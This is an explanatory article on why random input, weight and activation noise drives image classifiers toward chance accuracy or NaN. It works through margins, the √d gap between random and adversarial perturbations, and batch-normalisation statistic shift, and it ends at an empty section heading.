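# How random noise breaks image classifiers, and which architectures resist it

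## Image classifiers, random noise and two kinds of failure

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these chains, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Camera sensors and analog chips introduce random errors into the calculations, and researchers also add errors on purpose to test a network or make it more resistant to noise. If the errors are large enough, the classifier does no better than guessing. A noisy training run can also fail by producing NaN ("not a number", the computer's result for an undefined operation) instead of a value for the training error. These two failures have different causes, and either can happen without the other.

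### From pixels to a loss

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a colour picture of 100 × 100 pixels, which has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 30,000 in total. A classifier maps those numbers to a label. A smaller example is a greyscale image of a handwritten 7, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, which is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

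The simplest network for this image is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Its first layer multiplies the row of 784 pixel values by a matrix of weights, which gives a set of weighted sums of all the pixels, and adds a constant to each sum. Wesselink, Grooten and colleagues (2025) write this as xWᵀ + b in *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons*. The network then applies a nonlinear activation function to each result. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Without this nonlinear step, any number of layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication. The resulting values, called activations, go into the next layer, and so on until the last layer returns ten numbers called logits, one per digit. The digit with the largest logit is the prediction.

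A convolutional network, or CNN, starts with small filters instead. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by nine weights and sums the results, then moves along by one pixel and repeats this with the same weights. This produces a map of where a pattern occurs in the image. Pooling layers shrink such maps by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. LeNet, a digit classifier from 1998, alternates filtering and pooling. In the version taught in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning (*6.6 LeNet*), the final maps become one long vector, which passes through layers of 120 and 84 units to ten logits. An MLP ends in a similar way, but at the start each of its values depends on the whole picture, while a value in a CNN depends on a small patch. Sharing weights also makes CNNs small. For the same digits, *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) uses an MLP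 with 6.18 million parameters and a CNN with 111,000.

Logits can be any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Suppose there are three classes, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class, so it is 0.41 if the first class is the true class and 2.41 if the third is. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image. With a thousand classes, the loss is 6.91.

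Training lowers this loss using gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each number in the chain. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the gradient at the logits is the predicted probability minus 1 for the true class, and the predicted probability itself for every other class. In the example, where the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry these values back through the layers until every weight has its own gradient. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

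Each entry of the gradient at the logits lies between −1 and 1 however wrong the prediction is, provided the logits are finite and the computer evaluates the formula correctly. A bad prediction alone therefore does not make that gradient explode. If backpropagation goes one step further than training needs, it also yields a gradient for the pixels. Attackers use this gradient because it shows which change to the image would raise the loss fastest.

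### Four datasets, and what a guess scores on each

A network could memorise its training images, so researchers measure accuracy on a separate test set, as Hanada explains. Clean accuracy is the score on the unaltered test images, and noisy accuracy is the score on the same images with noise added. Most of the measurements on noise come from four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image (d) | Classes | Chance accuracy |
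|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 1% |
| ImageNet | photographs from the web | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and 10,000, according to Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*. ImageNet is far larger. The 2010 contest version has roughly 1.3 million training and 50,000 validation images, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). ImageNet pictures vary in size and are usually cropped to 224 × 224.

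If a test set holds equally many images of each class, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. A network can score this by giving every image the same answer, as well as by guessing at random. MNIST is slightly unbalanced, so always answering "1" gets 11.35% of its test set right. An accuracy of 11% under noise is therefore complete failure on MNIST, but on ImageNet it is over a hundred times better than guessing.

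### How much noise is σ = 0.1?

Additive noise consists of random numbers, drawn independently of the model, that are added to the pixels or to other values in the network. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, and its standard deviation σ sets the noise level. About 68% of the draws fall within one σ of zero and 95% within two. Uniform noise on [−a, a] takes every value in that range with equal likelihood. Its variance is the average of x² over the range, (1/(2a))∫x²dx from −a to a, which equals a²/3, so its standard deviation is a/√3, or about 0.58a. Uniform noise with a = 0.1 is therefore much weaker than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1; a would have to be about 0.17 for the standard deviations to match.

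The pixel scale causes more confusion. Image files store values from 0 to 255, and programs commonly divide by 255 before the network receives them, so σ = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is σ = 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. *RANDOM MASK* (2020) reports tests with σ from 1 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is 0.004 to 0.125 on the 0–1 scale. That range reaches only the two mildest of Cohen and Gilmore's nine levels, which run from 0.08 to 1.20. In *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019), a standard CNN on CIFAR-10 held up well to σ = 8, about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, and then lost accuracy sharply. Many programs also normalise the pixels, which creates a third scale. Cohen and Gilmore subtract 0.5 from each MNIST pixel and divide by 0.5, which doubles any noise already present. Noise of σ = 0.1 added after that step is therefore half as strong, relative to the image, as the same σ added before it.

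The noise on all the pixels together matters more than the noise on any one of them. The noise is a list of d numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each square averages σ², so the sum is close to dσ² and the length is close to σ√d. At σ = 0.1, the length is about 2.8 on MNIST, 5.5 on CIFAR and 39 on ImageNet. It hardly varies from draw to draw, because the large and small terms balance out when there are so many independent ones; on MNIST its standard deviation is about 0.07. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, so this faint noise changes an MNIST image as much as turning about eight black pixels white.

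The effect of noise also depends on how many pixels receive it. Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to 50 randomly chosen pixels of each MNIST image or to all 784. At the same σ, the noise vector for 50 pixels is about a quarter as long as the one for all 784. They compared networks trained by two methods. The networks that lost accuracy more slowly with noise on 50 pixels lost it faster with noise on every pixel.

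These lengths hold before clipping. Pixel values must lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so most test programs set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Cohen and Gilmore scale the image to 0–1, add the noise, clip, round to the 256 levels of an 8-bit file and only then normalise. Clipping makes the noise depend on the picture. On a black pixel, half of the Gaussian draws are negative and are clipped to 0, while the other half brighten it, by 0.4σ on average over all draws. Since about four fifths of an MNIST image is black, the real length at σ = 0.1 is nearer 2 than 2.8, and the background turns slightly grey. Yuan and colleagues used noise with far more extreme values than Gaussian noise. Their most extreme settings clipped about a third of all pixel values, so they left those settings out as unreliable. *RANDOM MASK* describes clipping the noise itself at ±2σ before adding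 it to the image, which affects about 5% of the draws regardless of the picture.

### Where the noise enters, and when

Input noise is added to the image, activation noise to the values that pass between layers, and weight noise to the learned parameters. Weights and activations lack the fixed scale that pixels have for judging σ. If typical weights are around 0.02, weight noise of 0.1 is five times as large. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) therefore compares the noise with the spread of the weights. When uniform noise was added to every weight, accuracy fell to near-random levels once the noise was well above the weights' average standard deviation. Activation noise is a practical concern on analog chips, which compute with voltages or currents that fluctuate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*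 (2025) describes tests that added noise to one layer at a time. The most sensitive layers were often the first or last, depending on the type of noise.

Experiments on noise differ in when they add it. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, perturb only the inputs to an already trained network. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) add noise during training and test on clean images, so any loss of accuracy comes from the effect of noise on learning. The noise there is multiplicative: a value x becomes x(1 + κZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian draw, so a value of zero stays at zero. At κ = 0.2 a CNN kept its usual accuracy of about 71%, and a small MLP could even improve. Stronger noise lowered the accuracy of both. Other researchers add noise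 at both stages, as in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), where the noise is part of the finished classifier and serves as a defence. "Noise lowers accuracy" can refer to any of these set-ups, and a σ that is harmless in one may do serious damage in another.

### Why some papers call random noise an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes from the model in order to cause an error. Random noise is not chosen to cause errors, but Kammonen and colleagues still call Gaussian noise on pixels a "random noise attack", and Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) list additive Gaussian and uniform noise among the attacks in *Foolbox*, a software package for testing classifiers. The term "attack" comes from security testing, where it covers any procedure that looks for a misclassified input. For these noise attacks, Foolbox searches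 for the smallest noise strength that changes the prediction, but it draws the noise pattern at random and does not use the model's gradients. The result is a threshold for each image rather than accuracy at a fixed σ.

An adversarial perturbation can raise the loss far more than random noise of the same size. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times its gradient. With random noise, these terms are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, so the loss typically changes by σ times the length of the gradient. If a perturbation of the same total length, σ√d, points along the gradient, none of the terms cancel and the loss rises √d times as much: 28 times on MNIST, 55 on CIFAR and 388 on ImageNet. The approximation fails for large steps, but it explains why clearly visible noise can leave a prediction unchanged while a nearly invisible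 adversarial change overturns it. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), the boundary between classes likewise ran close to an image in only one or a few directions, which random noise seldom hits.

For the same reason, passing a random test is weak evidence of how a classifier performs in the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails once in a billion draws; a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under Gaussian noise and adversarial errors come from the same weakness.

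### Useless predictions and undefined numbers

In the first kind of failure, every number in the network is finite and softmax still produces valid probabilities, but the predictions are about as accurate as random guesses. *PixelDefend* (2017) gives an artificial example. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 92.0% on clean images and 87.3% under random perturbations of size 8 on the 0–255 scale. The example adds a rule that returns a random label whenever a second model rates an image as too unusual. The rule applies to only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images but 9,874 of the perturbed ones, so the modified classifier gets about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones, without any numerical breakdown. Real networks can reach the same state under heavy noise. In the experiments of *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), predictions became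 random as the Gaussian noise grew, while the lengths of the gradients settled towards a single value. If the network is confident in its wrong answers, the loss may rise far above 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, but it stays finite.

The second failure is NaN, which arises from operations such as infinity minus infinity and can occur without noise. If a program computes softmax as the formula is written, the exponential of a large logit can overflow, meaning that it is too big for the number format and the computer stores infinity. The loss is then undefined, even if the image is clean and the largest logit belongs to the right class. Dive into Deep Learning's *3.3 Softmax Regression Implementation* removes this overflow by computing the loss directly from the logits in a rearranged form, without changing the network or the data.

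Noise in a test image doesn't change the classifier's weights, so accuracy returns to its clean level as soon as the noise stops. But if a NaN enters the weights during training, every later calculation that uses them also gives NaN, and the run has to restart from an earlier copy of the weights.

You may not be able to tell from accuracy alone which failure has occurred. When all ten logits are NaN, the Python library NumPy returns the first position as the largest, so the program predicts class 0 for every image. That gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.8% on MNIST, which looks like chance accuracy under heavy noise. Checking whether the logits are finite distinguishes the two failures.

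## How noise in the image lowers accuracy to chance

Noise changes a classifier's prediction when it moves the image across the boundary between two classes. How often this happens depends on the image's distance from the boundary, measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. For a classifier with one flat boundary, an exact formula gives this frequency. Noise can also harm networks with batch normalisation by pushing their internal values outside the range seen in training.

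### One flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by its weight and b is a constant. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Images with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the classes. An image's distance from this boundary is its margin, r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

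Gaussian noise n on the pixels changes the score to f(x) + w·n. The extra term is a sum of independent Gaussian draws, each times a constant, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The prediction flips if this term has the opposite sign to f(x) and is larger than f(x), which has size r‖w‖. After division by σ‖w‖, the question is how often a standard Gaussian draw falls below −r/σ. The usual symbol for the probability of a draw below t is Φ(t), so

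P(flip) = Φ(−r/σ)

| r/σ | σ for an image with margin 0.5 | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 46.0% |

As σ grows, the chance of a flip approaches 50% but never reaches it. Even when σ is ten times the margin, 54% of predictions stay the same. A flip corrects the prediction if the classifier was wrong about the clean image, so accuracy over a whole test set drifts towards 50%.

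The number of pixels does not appear in the formula because only the part of the noise along w can change the predicted class, and this part has standard deviation σ whether the image has 784 pixel values or 150,528. The rest of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary.

With ten classes, an image can have up to nine decision boundaries around it, and noise that pushes it across any of them causes an error, so the error rate can exceed 50%. When the noise level σ is large enough, the noise contributes far more than the image to every logit, and the prediction no longer depends on the image. Accuracy on ten balanced classes is then 10%.

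### Why random noise has to be √d times longer

The smallest adversarial perturbation for a linear classifier goes straight to the boundary, a distance r away. Random noise has length σ√d, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is only about σ. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) moved the image along a random direction, forwards or backwards, until the prediction changed, and compared the distance with r. A random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along w, so the distance is typically about r√d. An adversarial change also raises the loss about √d times as much as random noise of equal length.

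Noise of length r√d has σ = r, and the formula gives a flip in 15.9% of draws, so noise of this length does not reliably cause an error. Some directions run almost parallel to the boundary and reach it only at a great distance, so the theorem guarantees only a wide range for the distance along a single random direction, roughly 0.3 to 33 times r√d at one typical setting.

The theorem also covers perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation, but only from a random subspace with m dimensions, the required length is about r√(d/m). When m is one hundredth of d, the perturbation must be about ten times as long as the smallest one, and it may still be hard to see.

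Fawzi and colleagues tested this on two LeNets, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and on two ImageNet networks. They used 1,000 images for each network and subspaces with dimensions from a quarter to a hundredth of d. On average, the measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, which is impressive agreement for networks that are far from linear. But the smallest subspaces still had about 1,500 dimensions on ImageNet, so the averages do not cover a single random direction, the case closest to ordinary noise.

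Real boundaries are curved, and the curvature can make random noise more or less harmful. Noise of length r√d moves the image mostly sideways. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/(2R). With t = r√d, the bend is r²d/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove the √d result for curved boundaries under a similar condition, that the margin divided by R stays below a small constant times m/d.

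For a CIFAR image with margin 1, the boundary's radius of curvature R would have to be far above 1,500 for the boundary to be treated as flat. If the boundary is a sphere of radius 500 enclosing the image, noise of length 32 crosses it even with no component toward the nearest boundary point, whereas crossing a flat boundary would typically take a length of 55. More than half of the noise draws can then cause an error, which is impossible with a single flat boundary. If the boundary curves away from the image, random noise may never reach the wrong class.

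Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices of the input space around a few images. The boundaries looked nearly straight except where two of them met. The curvature estimated from these slices met the condition for subspaces with about d/1000 dimensions, which on ImageNet is again more than the single direction of purely random noise.

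### Networks that withstand noise but not attacks

The experiments in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* measured both weaknesses on the same images. Small CNNs learned to separate two classes at a time, taken from CIFAR-10, from Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 grey pictures of clothes) or from a collection of German traffic signs. Two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, chose among all 1,000 classes. For each correctly classified image, a search along the loss gradient found the shortest step that changed the prediction, up to a length of 5. Each image that had such a step then received 2,000 random perturbations, up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as long. (In high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so nearly every draw was close to the maximum length.)

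An image counted as sensitive to noise if even one of the 2,000 noise draws changed the classifier's prediction. This test is much stricter than measuring accuracy on one noisy copy.

| Test images | Open to the attack | Changed by noise 2× as long | 5× as long | 10× as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
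| Traffic signs, two classes | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | about 0 | about 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.4% |

The two-class rows give medians over several pairs of classes, and the noise columns give shares of the images that were open to the attack.

On CIFAR-10, the average length of the shortest attack ranged from 0.35 for cats against dogs to 1.47 for cars against horses. Noise ten times as long has σ between about 0.06 and 0.27 on the 0–1 pixel scale, which is moderate to heavy. When noise with σ of about 0.35 was added to one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed its label to "aeroplane". On ImageNet, noise ten times as long as the attack is much weaker because it is spread over 150,528 values. For an attack of length 1, its σ is 0.026. The ImageNet rows therefore show that noise is inefficient compared with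 an attack, but not that these networks withstand heavy noise.

The CIFAR-10 figure at ten times the attack length is also far too high for the simplest theory. For a flat boundary at distance ε and noise drawn from a ball of radius δ, the same work proves that

P(flip) ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2)

With δ = 10ε and d = 3,072, the chance that one draw changes an image's label is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should change at most 0.02% of the images, but in the experiments 40.6% changed. This may be partly because the attack searched in only one direction, so the true margin could be shorter than the attack length. Even with a flat boundary, a margin 0.6 times the attack length would produce an average of one label change in 2,000 draws. Curved boundaries could have the same effect.

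A gap between the classes allows the two properties to coexist. The theory includes a model without a gap, in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball. As the dimension d rises, the typical distance r from an image to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and so does σ, the size of the noise component that points toward the boundary. The ratio r/σ therefore stays constant. If the noise ball is as large as the data ball, about a quarter of all noise draws change the class, whether d is a thousand or a million. With a fixed gap, r stops shrinking while σ continues to shrink, and random errors become too rare to observe.

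### What errors in noise reveal about adversarial errors

Ford and colleagues use the margin formula in reverse. If a fraction μ of noisy copies is wrong, the distance to a flat boundary is

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If the decision boundary is flat, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts it at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. In three dimensions, noise at this level has a typical length of 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would be unsurprising. On CIFAR-10 the typical length is 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is. On this view, a flat boundary and a modest error rate in noise are enough to explain tiny adversarial perturbations.

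To test this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which each network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The largest departure came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarially perturbed images (adversarial training), whose errors were farther away than its error rate in noise suggested.

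Their second argument needs no assumption about the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to any region of image space that contains a fraction μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half. At least half of the noisy copies must then lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of that region. The median distance from the noisy copies to the region is greatest when the region has a flat edge. The inequality does not determine how far the clean image is from the region.

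A network that resists small adversarial perturbations can still be more vulnerable to random noise than an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network that adversarial training had made resistant to small perturbations, apparently because it had learned to threshold the pixels into black and white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Thresholding makes the decision boundary strongly non-linear, so the margin formula does not apply.

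Ford and colleagues treat errors in noise and adversarial errors as one problem, whereas *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* stresses that noise can fail to reveal adversarial weakness. The two claims are compatible, because a noise test measures the margin only if the noise is strong enough to cause errors that one can count. For a CIFAR image with margin 0.5 and a flat boundary, 2.3% of noisy copies fail at σ = 0.25, and a few thousand draws are enough to estimate the margin. At σ = 0.1 the failure rate is about three in ten million, so 2,000 draws would almost certainly all pass.

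The two papers disagree mainly about practice. Ford and colleagues recommend testing every proposed defence with noise. They have a good case, because several published ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers did not improve performance in Gaussian noise either. The 2023 paper argues that random noise is too inefficient for finding or removing adversarial errors and recommends adversarial training. Training on noise moderately improved adversarial robustness in Ford and colleagues' work, but in the 2023 paper it barely changed the share of images that could be attacked.

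### When the stored averages no longer fit

Noise is a random step that differs from draw to draw. In a deep network, it also changes the typical size of the activations in the same way for every image.

A batch normalisation layer standardises each channel, the map that one filter produces. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses a mean and variance stored during training on clean images, so that a prediction does not depend on which other images are in the batch.

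Consider a 3 × 3 edge filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 in its top and bottom rows and −2, 0, 2 in the middle row. Noise on the pixels adds a Gaussian term to the filter's output, with variance s² equal to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The squares sum to 12, so s² = 0.12 at σ = 0.1. Neighbouring pixels in a clean picture are usually similar, so the filter's output is mostly small. Suppose the stored mean is 0 and the stored variance v is 0.04. The noise is independent of the picture, so the variances add up to v + s² = 0.16. The standard deviation doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the normalization layer still divides by 0.2, so its outputs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of the 1 that later layers were trained on.

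ReLU turns this excess spread into a higher mean. If the values are Gaussian and centred on zero, their mean after ReLU is 0.4 times their standard deviation, so it rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. The next layer therefore receives inputs that are too high on average, at every position and in every image, even though the noise itself averaged zero. Averaging over more pixels does not remove this error, because its sign is no longer random. The next normalisation layer does not remove it either, because the stored mean it subtracts does not include the increase.

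Measurements on trained networks fit this account. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the means and variances in a randomly chosen layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. The values were similar for clean batches, even of different pictures, but differed considerably more between clean and noisy batches, even of the same pictures. As Gaussian noise rose through five levels of severity, the direction of the network's features moved further from that of the features for the clean images. Replacing the stored statistics brought the two directions closer again at all five levels.

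In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured how far the statistics had shifted in each layer. Within a family of corruptions, such as the different kinds of noise, the average shift predicted the error rate well.

### Re-estimating the averages on noisy images

Recomputing the mean and variance on a batch of noisy images corrects this. It needs no labels and doesn't change the trained weights. In the example, the layer would divide by 0.4, and its outputs would again have a standard deviation of 1.

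Both groups tested this on ImageNet-C, a version of the ImageNet validation images with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Three of the 15 are noise, and the others include blur, fog and compression. A standard ResNet-50 using its stored statistics averaged 39.2% accuracy across all the corruptions. Benz and colleagues re-estimated the statistics from 32 images and reached 48.7%. Schneider and colleagues, working independently, reached 50.7% using all 50,000 images for each corruption and severity. Benz and colleagues also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 73.9% to 84.3% on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, and that of a wide residual network from 53.0% to 65.3% on the CIFAR-100 version. The two groups' similar gains from the same starting point are good evidence that the effect is real, but we can't tell from averages over 15 corruptions how much of the gain came from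 Gaussian noise.

ImageNet-C scores reflect JPEG compression as well as noise, because the published images were compressed after the noise was added. Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary Inception v3 network scored 40.3% when Gaussian noise was added in memory and 36.6% on the published images. At the highest severity, a noise-trained version of the network scored 57% with noise added in memory and 10% on the published images.

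Re-estimation restores the scale of the activations but not the information that noise has obscured. In the edge-filter example, the image's contribution shrinks from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.5, and noise makes up three quarters of the variance. The ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so the 11.5 points it regains through re-estimation are less than a third of the accuracy it lost to the corruptions.

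The method also needs enough images. Without any help from the stored values, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images just to match the uncorrected network, and most of the gain arrived by 16 to 32. With smaller batches, they mix old and new statistics:

mean used = (N × stored mean + n × batch mean) / (N + n)

and likewise for the variance. Here n is the number of noisy images, and N sets how many images' worth of trust the stored value receives. With N = 16, a single noisy image helped slightly, though it carries only one seventeenth of the weight. With eight images and a well-chosen N, the ResNet-50 reached 48.6%, nearly as much as with thousands.

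The correction also requires every image in the batch to have the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together, it lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because a single mean and variance cannot fit both foggy and noisy images. The correction is therefore better suited to a camera with a constant noise level than to a stream of unrelated uploads.

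Batch normalisation is not the only cause of the weakness. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks without it, using two alternatives that store no batch averages. On ImageNet-C, these networks did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 with its stored statistics, but worse than the ordinary one with re-estimated statistics. Noise shifts the activations in networks without batch normalisation too, but they have no stored average to replace. The mismatch also depends on the training data. Re-estimating the statistics did not help a larger network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and it made the largest network pretrained this way slightly worse.

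### Confident answers from a few classes

If noise shifts the features by the same amount in every image, it raises the logits of some classes relative to others by a fixed amount. Suppose the last layer reads 500 features, each 0.4 too high, and the weights for "frog" are on average 0.03 larger than those for the other classes. The frog logit then gains 500 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 6 relative to the average of the other logits, whatever the image shows.

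Suppose also that the picture still adds 4 to the logit of its true class. For a noisy picture of a ship, the logits are 6 for frog, 4 for ship and 0 for the other eight classes, and softmax gives frog a probability of 87%. The network classifies every image as a frog, so it scores exactly 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. The evidence for the true class is intact, so subtracting the frog bonus would restore the correct prediction for every image. Re-estimated statistics can repair this kind of damage.

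Accuracy is also at chance when noise has overwhelmed the picture. If the ten logits are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 10, the largest exceeds the second largest by about 5 on average, so softmax is usually very confident even though the choice is arbitrary. Predictions may concentrate on a few classes here too, because in a linear classifier the noise in each logit is proportional to the length of that class's weight vector. If one vector is three times as long as each of the other nine, and all ten are at right angles to each other, that class gets about 31% of the predictions under very heavy noise.

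Accuracy doesn't reveal this bunching, since it stays at chance on a balanced test set however unevenly the predictions are spread across classes. The average loss is more informative. In the frog example it is about 1.9, lower than the 2.30 from giving every class equal probability, because the true class still ranks second. With random logits of standard deviation 10, it is above 15.

The frog example is only a calculation, and the average accuracies from Benz, Schneider and their colleagues do not show which classes the networks wrongly predicted. Counting a network's predictions for each class on a noisy test set would show how concentrated they are. If they cluster in a few classes, and re-estimating the mean and variance spreads them out and raises accuracy, the stored values caused the errors. If accuracy stays at chance, either the noise has hidden too much of the image or it has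 done damage that a new mean and variance cannot correct.

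## How noise in weights and hidden layers builds up with depth

Noise in an image enters a network only at the input, but on an analog chip every layer adds its own errors to those it receives and passes them all on. The harm depends mainly on the number of layers and on the size of the noise relative to the weights or activations it disturbs.

### Weight noise in one layer

Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Weight noise turns each weight wⱼ into wⱼ + eⱼ, where the eⱼ are independent random draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The output then contains an extra term, e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ. Each product eⱼxⱼ has variance σ²xⱼ², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the error has variance

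σ²(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = σ²‖x‖²

Suppose a layer has 512 inputs whose squares average 0.5, so ‖x‖² is 256. The error in each output then has a standard deviation of 0.32 at σ = 0.02 and 1.6 at σ = 0.1.

Doubling the inputs doubles both the correct output and the error from weight noise, so a stronger signal leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio improves only when the weights are larger.

Weight noise can also differ from pixel noise in its timing. A test program can draw it once and classify the whole test set with the same perturbed weights, so the network makes the same mistakes each time it sees the same images. On a chip, however, the noise may change with every calculation.

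### Growth from layer to layer

In a ReLU network with n units in every layer and independent random weights with mean zero and variance 2/n, the activations stay at a constant size from layer to layer. This variance is therefore a common starting point for training (the "He" initialisation).

Let q be the mean square of a layer's weighted sums before ReLU. The sums are as often negative as positive and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the squared activations average q/2 and ‖x‖² is nq/2. In the next layer, the weights contribute (2/n)(nq/2) = q to the mean square, and the noise contributes σ²(nq/2). Together,

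q_next = q(1 + nσ²/2)

The mean squared activation is half of q, so it grows by the same factor. For n = 512, the factor is 1.10 at σ = 0.02 and 3.56 at σ = 0.1.

In a linear approximation, the clean part of the signal stays the same size while noise increases the total, so the correlation between the noisy and clean values after L layers is (1 + nσ²/2)^(−L/2).

| σ (n = 512) | σ ÷ weights' standard deviation | Growth per layer | Correlation after 5 layers | After 20 layers |
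|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 1.006 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.64 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 3.56 | 0.04 | 0.000003 |

A correlation of 0.3 is still detectable because a layer has many units to average over. Two unrelated lists of 512 random numbers typically have a correlation of about ±1/√512, or ±0.04. A correlation of 0.3 is well above that level, but at σ = 0.1 the correlation with the clean signal after five layers is no larger than chance would produce.

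The third column follows from the second. The weights have standard deviation σ_w = √(2/n), so nσ²/2 = (σ/σ_w)², and the mean square grows by a factor of 1 + (σ/σ_w)² per layer. This growth depends only on the size of the noise relative to the weights. Noise with the same standard deviation as the weights doubles the mean square at every layer, whatever the width.

A layer that rescaled its values separately for each batch would undo the growth but would not raise the correlation. In a deep enough network, the values exceed the range of the number format, though the predictions fail long before that.

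### Additive and multiplicative activation noise

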